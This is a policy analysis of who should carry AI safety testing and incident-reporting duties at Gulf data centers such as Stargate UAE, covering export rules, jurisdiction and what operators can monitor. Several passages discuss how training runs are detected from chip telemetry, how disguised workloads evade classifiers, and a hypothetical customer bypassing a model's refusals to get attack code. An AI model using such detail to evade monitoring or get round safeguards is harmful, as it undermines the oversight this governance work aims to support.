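# Who should carry AI safety duties in foreign data centers: the host government, the US cloud operator or the model developer

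## The parties at a Gulf AI campus and the duties in question

Companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building some of the world's largest data centers for artificial intelligence and filling them with American chips. Several parties share each site. A local company may construct the buildings, an American company may run the machines, and a third company may supply the model that runs on them. Gulf law applies at the sites, and American law also covers most of the technology and many of the companies.

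Suppose a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, runs in a data center in Abu Dhabi, and a customer gets it to help break into a hospital's computer network. Somebody should have tested the model for that ability beforehand, and somebody must now tell an authority what happened. There are three serious candidates for these duties. The host government is the state where the data center is located. The cloud operator is the company that runs the computing cluster from day to day and rents it out (the largest are called hyperscalers). The model developer is the company that trains the model or decides how to release it.

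### Who does what at Stargate UAE

The best-documented site is Stargate UAE, a computing cluster in Abu Dhabi that will draw 1 gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The Emirati company G42 is building it for OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to G42's (2025) announcement that it had received American approval to import chips. Nvidia supplies those chips and Cisco supplies the network connections and security, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) on mohamedbinzayed.ae, the UAE president's website.

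The cluster is the first part of a larger campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt site covering 10 square miles, which G42 would build and several US companies would help to operate. The American and Emirati presidents attended its unveiling in May 2025. The war with Iran followed, with missile and drone attacks on the Gulf states. Emirati officials will now probably spread the later phases over several sites around the country, while the first phase goes ahead where it is, according to people familiar with the plans who spoke to Reuters (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). A duty that applied only inside the campus boundary could therefore miss most of the 5 gigawatts.

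Only some details of the campus's ownership are public. The Emirati company G42 pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Kamel (2025), in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, reported that G42's subsidiary Khazna Data Centres is among the companies developing the site. Neither G42 nor OpenAI named the landowner when announcing the project, but the UAE's authority over the site comes from its location and does not depend on who owns the land. In *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, the research group Epoch AI thinks G42 likely owns the chips. The American approval allows G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. G42 is the landlord, but other companies will run the site.

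Those other companies are OpenAI and Oracle. Both the Emirati account and the IEEE ComSoc report name the two as joint operators, without dividing the work between them. Oracle's business is renting out computing capacity, so it might look after the machines while OpenAI looks after its models, but that is a guess. OpenAI is the model developer, the main tenant (a tenant rents capacity in the data center) and one of the two operators. If a drafter writes only "the operator shall report", each company can say it thought the other would.

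Epoch AI listed the site at 0 megawatts in operation when it updated its page on November 18, 2026, but its most recent satellite image was then a year old and could not have shown a recent start-up. The head of Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, had promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026. The first batch of chips had arrived by about May, according to an Emirati statement in Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. In late October, G42 still expected to start in 2026 but had given no specific date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Epoch projected 200 megawatts by December 1 and the full gigawatt around January 2028.

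The duties must be assigned without waiting for Stargate, though, because American models already run in the UAE. OpenAI has a local service on chips in data centers there, and Abu Dhabi officials use it to check permit applications against the emirate's rules, starting with food imports, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). Microsoft also has data centers in the country, and says that by late 2025 it had brought in chips equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s and held licenses for another 60,400.

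All of this is inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests rather than training a new one. Inference also seems to be the main plan for the campus, since the Commerce Department promoted it as a place from which American companies could serve nearly half the world's population with little delay. If so, a developer will often have trained a model and tested it in the United States before anyone in Abu Dhabi can use it. A testing rule that covers only models trained on the site would then apply to very few of the models run there.

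Humain, which Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund backs, leads the kingdom's main project. It plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). TechRound reported that it has $23 billion in partnerships with Amazon's cloud business AWS and with AMD, Nvidia, Cisco and Qualcomm. Four of those five mainly sell hardware. Stargate UAE has one named developer as its customer and two American companies as its operators, but Humain's partner list alone does not show who will run each cluster or whose models will run on it. If Humain runs a cluster itself, the cloud operator will be a company that the host state backs, and a rule that assumes an American operator will not work there.

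### Nvidia, G42 and Washington

Three other parties have obvious influence over these sites. Nvidia is the easiest to exclude from the duties, because a chip supplier doesn't choose the model or the customer and has no particular reason to know what either is doing.

G42 is a "host-linked company", meaning one that the host government owns or is close to. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it, according to The Straits Times. Kamel describes it as backed by Mubadala, and Middle East Eye calls it state-owned. The term describes a company's ties but not its role, and G42 has several roles. At Stargate UAE, it is the builder and landlord. It is also a distributor through its subsidiary Inception42, which has a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools. Wherever G42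 rents out its own supercomputers, it is a cloud operator and should carry an operator's duties. These supercomputers could become a large share of the total computing capacity. Under an earlier plan described by Middle East Eye, 400,000 chips would go to American-managed projects in the UAE and 100,000 directly to G42.

Most of these companies have their headquarters in the United States, which makes it their home government. It can order them to test and report, and it can attach conditions to the chips, as it did most recently in a July 2026 export rule for the UAE. It is best seen as an enforcer and a possible recipient of reports. The host government can fill both roles too, but it is also a candidate to carry the duties itself. It has authority over everyone on the site, whatever their nationality, and could set up its own body to test models and collect reports there, whereas an American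 agency would need an invitation.

### When one company holds two roles

The three candidates are roles, and a single company can fill more than one of them. Microsoft, for example, offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic, open-source models, and its own models in its UAE data centers. When a customer in Dubai uses an Anthropic model there, Microsoft is the cloud operator and Anthropic is the developer, but Microsoft fills both roles if the customer switches to a Microsoft model. Microsoft has also invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board in 2024, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025).

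Google is in a similar position, since it trains the Gemini models and rents out computing capacity. According to Transformer, it announced a partnership with Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund in late 2024, reportedly as the starting point for a $100 billion AI hub.

Drafters should therefore attach each duty to a function, such as "whoever decides to release the model" or "whoever controls access to the cluster", and never to a company or a type of company. Some proposals rely on the operator to monitor the developer. Where the two are the same company, that check is lost, so the rule must assign it to an outsider.

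### Testing, reporting and guarding the chips

Safety testing means checking a model for abilities or behavior that could cause grave harm, both before and while people use it. For example, before a release, biologists working for the developer might try to get the model to coach them through growing a dangerous virus. They would try first with the model's safeguards off, to learn what it can do, and again with them on, to learn whether the safeguards stop it from helping.

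An incident report notifies an authority that a model, its safeguards or its security has failed in a way that caused serious harm or could have. For example, if a cloud operator in Abu Dhabi found that a customer had bypassed a model's refusals and was collecting working attack code, the report would identify the model, describe the failure and explain what the company had done about it. The failure would count even if nobody had been hurt yet. Many other data center problems fall outside the definition. Iranian attacks damaged two AWS data centers in the UAE in March 2026 and disrupted the company's cloud services in the region for months. The loss was serious, but no model or safeguard malfunctioned, and an authority that received an "AI incident" report for every power cut would soon stop reading them.

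Current deals focus instead on guarding the chips. When the Commerce Department described the campus in 2025, the protections it listed were measures against diversion and stronger know-your-customer checks. Diversion means that chips, or access to them, end up with people the United States wants to exclude. Know-your-customer checks require a cloud operator to establish who its tenants are and what they want the capacity for. The computing capacity was for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. G42 has its own compliance framework for the imported chips.

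These goals are sensible, but they do almost nothing to protect the hospital. Even if every chip is in its rack and every tenant is properly vetted, an employee of an approved tenant can use a valid password to get dangerous help from a model that nobody tested. The two kinds of duty overlap in one case, the theft of a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that amount to the model itself. Security rules exist to prevent the theft, and a reporting rule would require someone to disclose it.

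The closest thing to an exception is a binding agreement that Microsoft and G42 made alongside the $1.5 billion investment, after consulting both governments. It commits the two companies to meet or exceed American standards on "responsible AI", cybersecurity, export controls and customer checks. When Microsoft described the agreement, it did not specify what either company must test or whom it must tell when something goes wrong. The agreement also binds only Microsoft and G42, so OpenAI and Oracle would need their own arrangement at Stargate UAE.

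### What a good allocation has to do

Three standards help in choosing who should carry these duties. The most basic is whether anyone can enforce them, which takes an authority that can detect a breach and impose a penalty that matters to the company. Distance makes both harder. Konstantin Pilz, a researcher on AI chips, told Transformer in 2024 that the more computing capacity sits outside the United States, the less influence Washington has over whether people use it responsibly. Enforcement by the host government has a different problem, at least in the UAE, where a regulator might have to punish a company that the national security adviser controls.

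A rule should also respect the host's sovereignty, its right to govern what happens on its own soil. This is partly a matter of principle and partly self-interest, since the host can refuse entry to inspectors it never agreed to. Sovereignty would cause friction at Stargate UAE. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished cluster will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. If one of those models failed inside a ministry, a full incident report to Washington would tell a foreign government what the ministry was using the model for. Respect for sovereignty depends on whether the host has agreed to the duty and how much of its own business the duty would expose. American orders that bypass Abu Dhabi entirely are the obvious example of a rule that does well on enforcement and badly on sovereignty.

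The remaining standard is whether the rule leaves anyone unaccountable. For each model and each kind of failure, there should be one primary bearer, the party that answers first if nobody did the testing or sent the report. A second party should have a backstop duty, which applies when the primary bearer fails or doesn't exist. The backstop matters in practice because Microsoft's list of models in the UAE already includes open-source ones. The developer of such a model may have published it for anyone to download, may be based in a country with no part in any of these deals, and may not know that a copy is running in Abu Dhabi.

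## What each party can see, record and stop

A party can't fulfill a duty if it can't tell when the duty applies. Suppose a rule required G42, as the landlord of Stargate UAE, to report every attempt to misuse a model there. Neither hiring a compliance team nor being fined would enable G42 to report these attempts, because a landlord doesn't see what people ask OpenAI's models to do.

Whoever carries a safety duty also needs some way to act. An operator that can shut off a customer but can't see what the customer is doing has to wait for a warning, and will then probably shut off too much. Testing is even more demanding, because the tester has to run the model itself for as long as the tests take.

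### The host government and the power meter

The host government knows a lot about the hardware because the chips pass through its customs and it decides who may build and who may connect to the grid. It could hardly overlook a project this large. According to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, the full campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country uses now.

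Outsiders can also follow some of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that tracks large sites through satellite images and building permits. The Straits Times reports that UAE officials are considering building some facilities underground and putting the most sensitive ones inside mountains. That may make tracking harder for outsiders, but the host's own inspectors could still enter.

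A government can roughly estimate a data center's computing power from its electricity meter. An AI accelerator, the specialized chip that does the arithmetic, needs about 2 kilowatts together with its supporting equipment, so a block drawing 100 megawatts, half of what Stargate UAE is due to start with, holds about 50,000 of them. If each completes 10^15 useful FLOP (arithmetic operations) per second, the block completes 5 × 10^19 per second. At that rate, it takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, to pass 10^26 FLOP, the training total at which some laws treat a model as a frontier model. A full gigawatt would take just over two days.

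These assumptions fit the GB300, the chip that Nvidia is supplying. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists it at 2.12 kilowatts all-in and 2,500 trillion operations per second in BF16, a common number format for training. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so 40% of the listed speed, or 10^15 operations per second, is a reasonable guess. At 30%, the run would take a month. Nvidia's specification works out at 5,000 trillion per chip, probably because it counts a shortcut, rarely used in training, that skips multiplications by zero. A drafter who used that number would estimate that the run takes only 12 days.

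Cooling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimated that 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment at a site in the Texas heat would need about 2 gigawatts for the whole facility. If the 2 kilowatts per accelerator leave the cooling out, then by the same ratio a reading of 100 megawatts for a whole site means only 35,000 accelerators, and the run takes 33 days. The American approval for G42 covers the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, so those chips alone could finish such a run in about a month. A grid company's meter can also read too low, because it misses power generated on site. Epoch AI noted that another Texas site gets part of its power from natural gas on the premises. Customs records help here, because if a site uses far more power than its declared chips could, somebody should count the chips there.

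Newer chips will shorten these times. Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt at Stargate UAE will match the computing power of about 2 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips. At 40% of their listed speed, that many H100s would pass 10^26 FLOP in about a day and a half.

A government can learn from the meter that somebody could be training a frontier model, but not whether anybody is. Accelerators also draw power when they answer chatbot requests, so three weeks of heavy use might be one large training run or a popular app. If the later phases of the campus are built at several sites, someone will also have to add the readings together.

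Confirming that a training run took place would not show what the model can do. One company might use 10^26 FLOP to train a model that translates well but is very poor at hacking, while another uses the same amount to train one that writes working attack code. Some dangerous models may also need less compute than that. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that a model can make up for a smaller training run by working longer on each answer. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in another. The bigger problem in the Gulf is that many models will arrive already trained, so the meter will have no training run to detect.

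The host government's ways of stopping a model are just as crude. It can cut the power, refuse the next shipment of chips or send in the police, and each affects every customer in the building. The host may learn more where G42 runs the machines, because of who controls G42, but it is then relying on what a cloud operator can see.

### What a cloud operator can learn without reading customer data

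The operator is much closer to the work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles it could play for a regulator: securing the machines, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules against them. How much an operator could do without reading its customers' code or data differs a good deal from role to role.

Record keeping is the easiest task, because operators already keep most of the records for billing and fixing faults. They know a customer's name, payment details and internet addresses, which machines it ordered and how many hours it used them. Many also log power draw and the traffic between machines. A dishonest customer can give a false name, but it would find it very hard to hide how many chip-hours it used. After an incident, these records let an investigator trace an account to a real company.

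The cloud operator has to guard and lock the building, keep firmware up to date and defend the network, while the customer has to protect its own software and passwords. Heim and colleagues thought that a careful operator and a careful customer could together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not hackers working for a state. This division of duties also affects who would notice a theft of model weights. The operator might spot a break-in to its building or network, but a thief who logged in with a developer's stolen password would look like the developer.

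Some verification tasks are much harder than others. The operator can check customers' identities, since few customers rent enough chips to matter and it can investigate those few as thoroughly as a bank investigates a risky client. It can also estimate how much computation each tenant uses by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours of use, much as in the 100-megawatt example. This gives an upper limit, which the operator can lower by measuring how busy the chips were. If a customer divides its work among several operators, however, each will underestimate the customer's total computation.

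The operator can probably also tell what kind of work a tenant is doing. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic among them and little to or from the internet. A service that answers users exchanges data with the internet all day. Early programs that classify workloads by such signs had reached 95% accuracy on one research dataset, but Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each false alarm went to a regulator.

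Newer results are better. Rahman and Tajdari (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a classifier to separate training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time, catching 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagging about 3% of the other work. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases, in which the researchers had disguised the training in ways that were new to the classifier. The largest machines in the study had eight chips. Encouragingly, training spread over several chips was easier to detect than training on one, but the same accuracy may not hold for 50,000 chips.

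An operator can tell from these signs, with some confidence, that a tenant has trained a very large model, but not which model the tenant is running, what data went into it or whether anyone ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues found that checking such details was impossible without access to the customer's code or data.

A cloud operator can lock out a customer within minutes, but it can't block one model and leave the customer's other work running, because it doesn't know which work uses that model. Suppose Oracle operates the machines at Stargate UAE and somebody uses an OpenAI model running there to attack a hospital. The attacker is OpenAI's customer and doesn't appear in Oracle's billing records. Oracle sees only that its tenant's chips are busy, and it can stop the attack only by cutting off OpenAI.

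### Checking the operator's own readings

A government that relies on these readings also has to trust the operator. Rahman and Tajdari write that an operator can believe what the chips report when a tenant is hiding something, because the operator controls the machine. But if the operator is hiding something, it also controls the software that passes the readings on, so their method works only if the chips have hardware that prevents tampering. Today's chips offer few readings that an outsider can trust in this way, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026).

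An inspector could measure a chip's power use directly. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. With five seconds of data, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training was recognizable mainly by the point in each cycle when the chip updates the model's weights.

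The inspector owns the probe, so the operator can't simply feed it false numbers. However, someone has to attach it to the chip's power supply and probably stay on site to watch it. The electricity meter at the site boundary is no substitute. The host government could arrange this access more easily than anyone else, but at a cluster run by Humain or G42 it would be inspecting a company it backs. It would still learn only what type of work the chip was doing.

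Where the developer is itself an operator, as OpenAI is at Stargate UAE, Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

### Whole machines, encryption and confidential computing

How much the operator can see depends on the type of service it rents out. In ordinary cloud service, it runs its own software underneath the customer's and can take chip readings from there. Under a "bare metal" arrangement, the customer gets the whole machine and is responsible for all the software on it. The operator still controls the network and can measure power and traffic from outside the machine, but it can no longer read the chips through its own software. Large AI tenants usually have machines to themselves, so the drafters of a Gulf rule should expect bare metal. If the rule depends on chip readings, the lease has to guarantee that the operator can take them.

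Encryption hides the contents of files and messages, but the operator still sees how much data moves, when, and between which machines. This information helps it recognize a training run.

Confidential computing also protects data while the chip is processing it. The work runs in a sealed part of the chip that even someone with full control of the machine can't read. An operator therefore can't check on its tenant by reading the data, but the chip can issue a signed statement about what ran inside the sealed part. A developer could use such a statement to prove that it ran a particular test on a particular model and got a particular result, without showing anyone the model.

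Sealed execution would fill the largest gap in what operators can verify, but it isn't ready. In 2024, Heim and colleagues noted that nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use. Ansari reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon in 2026 and found that none offered sealed execution through the ordinary interface to their models. He expected that introducing it would take two or three years if a regulator demanded it.

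### The developer's view of the model and its users

The developer can run the model however it likes, including without safeguards. It can compare versions and retrain the model if a test goes badly. When it also runs the service, it can see the users.

Ansari lists 20 ways to govern a model in use rather than in training, and finds that commercial products already exist for 15 of them. The developer can identify the account behind each request, count how much text goes in and out, filter answers, limit how fast a customer can send requests and suspend an account. In the hospital case, a filter might flag the requests for attack code. The developer could then trace them to one account and close it without interrupting anyone else's work, which neither the host government nor Oracle could do.

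However, developers don't keep records of past requests for long. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and Google keeps its logs for 90. Some customers can arrange for OpenAI to keep no logs, and a government ministry might well ask for this. A filter could still catch a bad request as it arrived, but if the damage came to light two months later, the developer would have little to put in its incident report. The logs also show which region handled a request, but not which chip. If a duty depends on which country's data center processed the request, the operator's records may be needed to establish the location.

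A developer knows the most about its model's dangers, but it also earns money by releasing the model, and outsiders have to take its word for the test results. Ansari found that none of the providers he studied signs its test reports in a way that would let others check them.

Ansari also rated each of the 20 methods against different opponents. Thirteen were adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, and three were adequate against a user with the resources of a state. None was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, meaning a party that runs the model for others, and 17 were plainly inadequate. These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgment (a second person re-rated how ready seven of the methods were for use and agreed on five), but the last result makes sense, because a host-linked company that runs an American model on its own cluster may control the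 machines that hold the filters, the logs and the off switch. A developer that wants to keep seeing how its model is used has to secure that access before handing over the weights.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer secure them, and anyone can retrain them to weaken the safeguards. When a cloud company offers an open model as a service, as Microsoft does in the UAE, it handles the requests and can filter them much as a developer would. When a tenant loads the model onto rented machines, the operator knows who the tenant is and how many chips it uses, but probably nothing about the model.

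### Who can see and who can stop

In the table below, "see" means a party can learn of the matter without another party telling it. "Stop" means it can halt the problem without cutting off unrelated users. Legal powers, such as a government's power to order someone else to act, don't count.

| Duty | Host government | Cloud operator | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a possible frontier training run | See, but only that one is possible | See and stop, tenant by tenant | See and stop, for its own runs |
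| Test a model for dangerous abilities | Neither | Neither | See and stop |
| Report misuse of a model that its developer serves | Neither | Neither; it could only cut off the developer | See and stop, though old requests may be gone |
| Report misuse of an open model that the operator offers as a service | Neither | See and stop | Neither |
| Report misuse of an open model that a tenant installed itself | Neither | Stop, once somebody warns it | Neither |
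| Report the theft of model weights | Neither | See and stop, in its buildings and network | See and stop, in its own accounts and software |

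## Which government can compel which party

A government that can't see what a model is doing can still order another party to test it or report on it. At least two governments have some right to give that order at a Gulf data center, and each would have trouble enforcing part of it.

### Authority over a place and authority over a company

Territorial jurisdiction is a state's authority over what happens on its soil. Nationality jurisdiction is its authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes both as recognized principles of international law and adds that the territorial principle also covers conduct with substantial effects inside a state.

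At Stargate UAE, the UAE has territorial jurisdiction over everyone on the site, including OpenAI and Oracle. The United States has nationality jurisdiction over OpenAI and Oracle but not over G42. If the hospital in the earlier example is in Germany, Germany also has a claim to jurisdiction because the attack did its damage there.

A company usually has the nationality of the country that registered it, so if Oracle runs its part of the cluster through a subsidiary registered in the UAE, that subsidiary is Emirati. The US government can still order the American parent to make the subsidiary comply. A rule that relies on nationality jurisdiction should therefore name the parent and make it responsible for its subsidiaries' compliance.

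A state may make rules for its companies abroad, but it may not send police or inspectors into another country to enforce them without that country's consent. An American agency can fine OpenAI, demand its records in San Francisco and take its executives to court, but it can't enter a data center in Abu Dhabi on its own authority to copy the logs. The UAE can search the data center and withdraw permits, but if OpenAI keeps its test results in California, the UAE can get them only by threatening OpenAI's business in the Gulf.

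Richardson and colleagues also distinguish a legal claim from actual control, which they think depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. Most of an American developer's testing evidence is in the United States, so Washington can enforce a testing duty fairly easily. Evidence about an incident may be in both the United States and the host country.

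### How much computing American companies operate abroad

Richardson and colleagues also tried to measure how far nationality jurisdiction over operators could reach. They searched for data center projects in 193 countries by putting a standard question to the AI search tool Perplexity. Where that found nothing clear, they searched the web and industry databases themselves. After reviewing every entry by hand, they had a dataset of 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, with $360 billion of investment. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it.

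US companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment, so the average US-operated project was worth about four times as much as the average of the rest. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects, which made up 5% of the investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, US companies operated 27%, which made up 56% of the investment.

The researchers then estimated a worldwide total, starting from a figure by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of capacity is in the United States. If American companies also operate 48% of the remaining 46%, American jurisdiction could reach about 76% of the world's computing capacity (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). Replacing the 48% with the share for AI projects would raise the total to 80%. These totals are less certain than the 48%, because Synergy counted hyperscale data centers, while the 775 projects also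 include other facilities, such as government supercomputers.

The 48% estimate of the American share also has limitations. The researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf deals. They used investment as a proxy for computing capacity, although a dollar buys more capacity in some countries than in others. They also did not identify the operator for 36% of the investment, so the American share could range from 48%, if none of those operators is American, to 84%, if all of them are.

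The definition of an operator also matters, because Washington may have authority over some companies that count as operators but can see no more of a model than G42 can as a landlord. The starting list of American operators included Equinix, which mostly rents out space and power for other companies' machines. The researchers checked what each company did at each site, but running a building was enough to count as an operator.

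Stargate UAE fits the general pattern because both of its operators are American, but clusters that G42 or Humain runs itself do not. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026), so the United States cannot claim jurisdiction over it based on nationality. AWS does plan to provide up to 50 megawatts in the kingdom's first "AI Zone" by 2028 as part of its work with Humain, but that is less than 1% of Humain's planned capacity.

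The US government can exert control over clusters without an American operator only through their chips. Every AI project in the dataset for which chip information was available used American designs.

### The July 2026 export rule

American export law still applies to advanced chips after they leave the United States. An Emirati company needs permission to receive a chip and again to transfer it, even to another company in the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, changed who needs a license in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a rule published in the Federal Register that took effect on July 10, 2026.

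The rule keeps the license requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE, but makes an exception when the final recipient and all end users are on an approved list. The list has three groups:

- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. State-owned corporations, contractors and grantees don't share this approval.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027.
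- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries.

Someone writing a safety rule could use this list, because the companies on it have something to lose. If BIS removed one, that company would have to apply for licenses again while its competitors kept buying freely. Washington can penalize G42 this way without any authority over it as a company.

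But the list would be a poor definition of who has safety duties. It leaves out Anthropic, presumably because Anthropic isn't importing chips to the UAE, although Microsoft offers its models there. It also leaves out Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that is helping to develop the Stargate site. The rule relies on the general definition of an end user and doesn't address tenants who only rent time on others' chips. Approval also doesn't require anyone to test a model or report an incident.

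The license-free approvals also have a drawback for safety. BIS can attach conditions to an individual license, and a company that needs a new license every few months has a reason to meet them. Once BIS has given a standing approval, it has fewer occasions to ask for anything. It still has one at the start, when a company applies to join the list. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and could use that time to ask how the applicant tests its models.

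G42 has already accepted some monitoring to get access to chips. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", which would let American officials check that nobody was using its clusters in breach of export rules. The plan may be less settled than Helberg suggested, since in April the State Department described G42 and its American partners as still "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The system would be another means of guarding the chips and would do little for the hospital.

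### If G42 becomes an American company

In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply again to stay on the list. The binding note beside their names, however, ends their approval on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, with no exception for a company that has become American. G42 would therefore probably need BIS to act even if it became a U.S. company.

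It isn't clear what would count as a conversion. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that the rule doesn't define the phrase. *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reads it as requiring an American headquarters. According to TNW's summary of a Bloomberg report, G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and another option is a new company in the United States, but they had made no final decision.

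The choice matters a lot for jurisdiction. If American investors bought a majority of the shares, G42 would still be an Emirati company, but with an American parent. The US government could order the parent to use its votes to make G42 comply. It could also write a rule for foreign companies that Americans own or control, as it did in its Iran sanctions. How well these measures worked would depend on the sale agreement. An American owner with 51% of the shares might have little say over daily operations if the Emirati side kept the right to choose the managers.

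A new American company would be under US nationality jurisdiction from the start, but the US government would gain direct authority only over what that company did. If the company owned the chips while G42 kept the staff and the customers, it would know little about the models running on them. To carry safety duties, the new company would need to run the clusters.

Moving a company's headquarters to the United States would help most with enforcement. American courts could then hear almost any kind of claim against the company, and its senior managers and many of its records would be in the country too.

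The UAE would keep its territorial jurisdiction over the machines under any of these changes. Two governments could then give G42 orders directly, which would make conflicting orders more likely.

If April passes without a conversion or a notice from BIS, G42 would have to get approved again or apply for individual licenses, as it did for its first 35,000 chips. The rule doesn't require G42 to return any chips. The lapse would inconvenience G42 but could make a safety rule easier to introduce, because BIS could make each new license conditional on someone having tested any frontier model that would run on the chips.

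### When one government demands records and another forbids it

Richardson and colleagues note that several countries, including the United States and China, have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever it is stored. The US law, the CLOUD Act of 2018, requires communications and cloud companies within American jurisdiction to obey valid orders for data they control, even if the data is on a server abroad.

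In the hospital case, American prosecutors could use the act to get OpenAI's logs from Abu Dhabi, but they would first have to know about the attack and suspect a crime. The act doesn't require anyone to report an incident, and prosecutors can't use it to recover logs that OpenAI deleted after 30 days. A government that wants to learn about failures it doesn't already suspect needs a separate reporting rule.

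The host government may forbid the same disclosure. The UAE's 2021 data protection law restricts transfers of personal data abroad, and its cybercrime law of the same year punishes people who disclose confidential government data. Saudi Arabia also sets conditions on sending personal data abroad and has separate policies for classifying government data, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

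Suppose an OpenAI model in an Emirati ministry leaks confidential files to an outsider. An American rule might require OpenAI to send the US government the full record of the leak, including the files. If Emirati law treats the files as secret, OpenAI would have to break one country's law or the other's, and its employees in Abu Dhabi could go to prison. OpenAI couldn't count on an American court to excuse it for withholding the files, because American courts have considered foreign secrecy laws without treating them as an automatic defense since a 1987 Supreme Court case about French documents.

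This problem is much worse for reporting than for testing. A developer can test a model in the United States before release, on questions its own staff have written, without using Emirati secrets. But an incident report may describe what a real customer was doing. Even then, a regulator usually needs to know which model failed, how it failed and whether the failure could happen elsewhere, and the developer can explain most of that without attaching the ministry's files.

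An agreement between the governments would be the best solution. The CLOUD Act lets the United States make such agreements and gives companies a specific way to challenge orders that would break a partner country's law. Britain signed the first agreement in 2019. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate with host countries in a similar way before it could make much use of its authority over operators.

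### Suing a company that belongs to a state

A company linked to the host government might also argue that American courts lack power over it because it is part of a foreign state. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, foreign states and many of the companies they own are immune from lawsuits in the United States unless an exception applies.

The Supreme Court decided in 2003 that a company qualifies for this protection through ownership only if the state itself holds a majority of its shares, not if it holds them through another company. Humain may not qualify on ownership, because the Saudi state holds its stake through the Public Investment Fund, but it could still argue that it is an "organ" of the state. G42 has a weaker case on ownership if Sheikh Tahnoun and private investors hold most of it, but its full ownership isn't public.

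A state-owned company that qualifies for immunity can still lose it in lawsuits over commercial activity, and renting out computers is commercial whoever does it. The activity must also have a link to the United States, such as a direct effect there. An attack on a hospital in Ohio might provide that link, but an attack on one in Germany probably wouldn't. In a 2023 case against the Turkish bank Halkbank, the Supreme Court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act doesn't protect state-owned companies from criminal prosecution, but it left open whether common law might.

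A company can also waive its immunity in advance, so an American partner could insist on a waiver before signing a contract with Humain or G42. Immunity doesn't prevent BIS from blocking chip shipments, since BIS can do that without suing anyone.

Under the July rule, the approval for UAE government agencies has no expiry date. This is oddly generous, because these agencies have the strongest claim to immunity of anyone on the list and can buy chips for themselves without any American company on the site.

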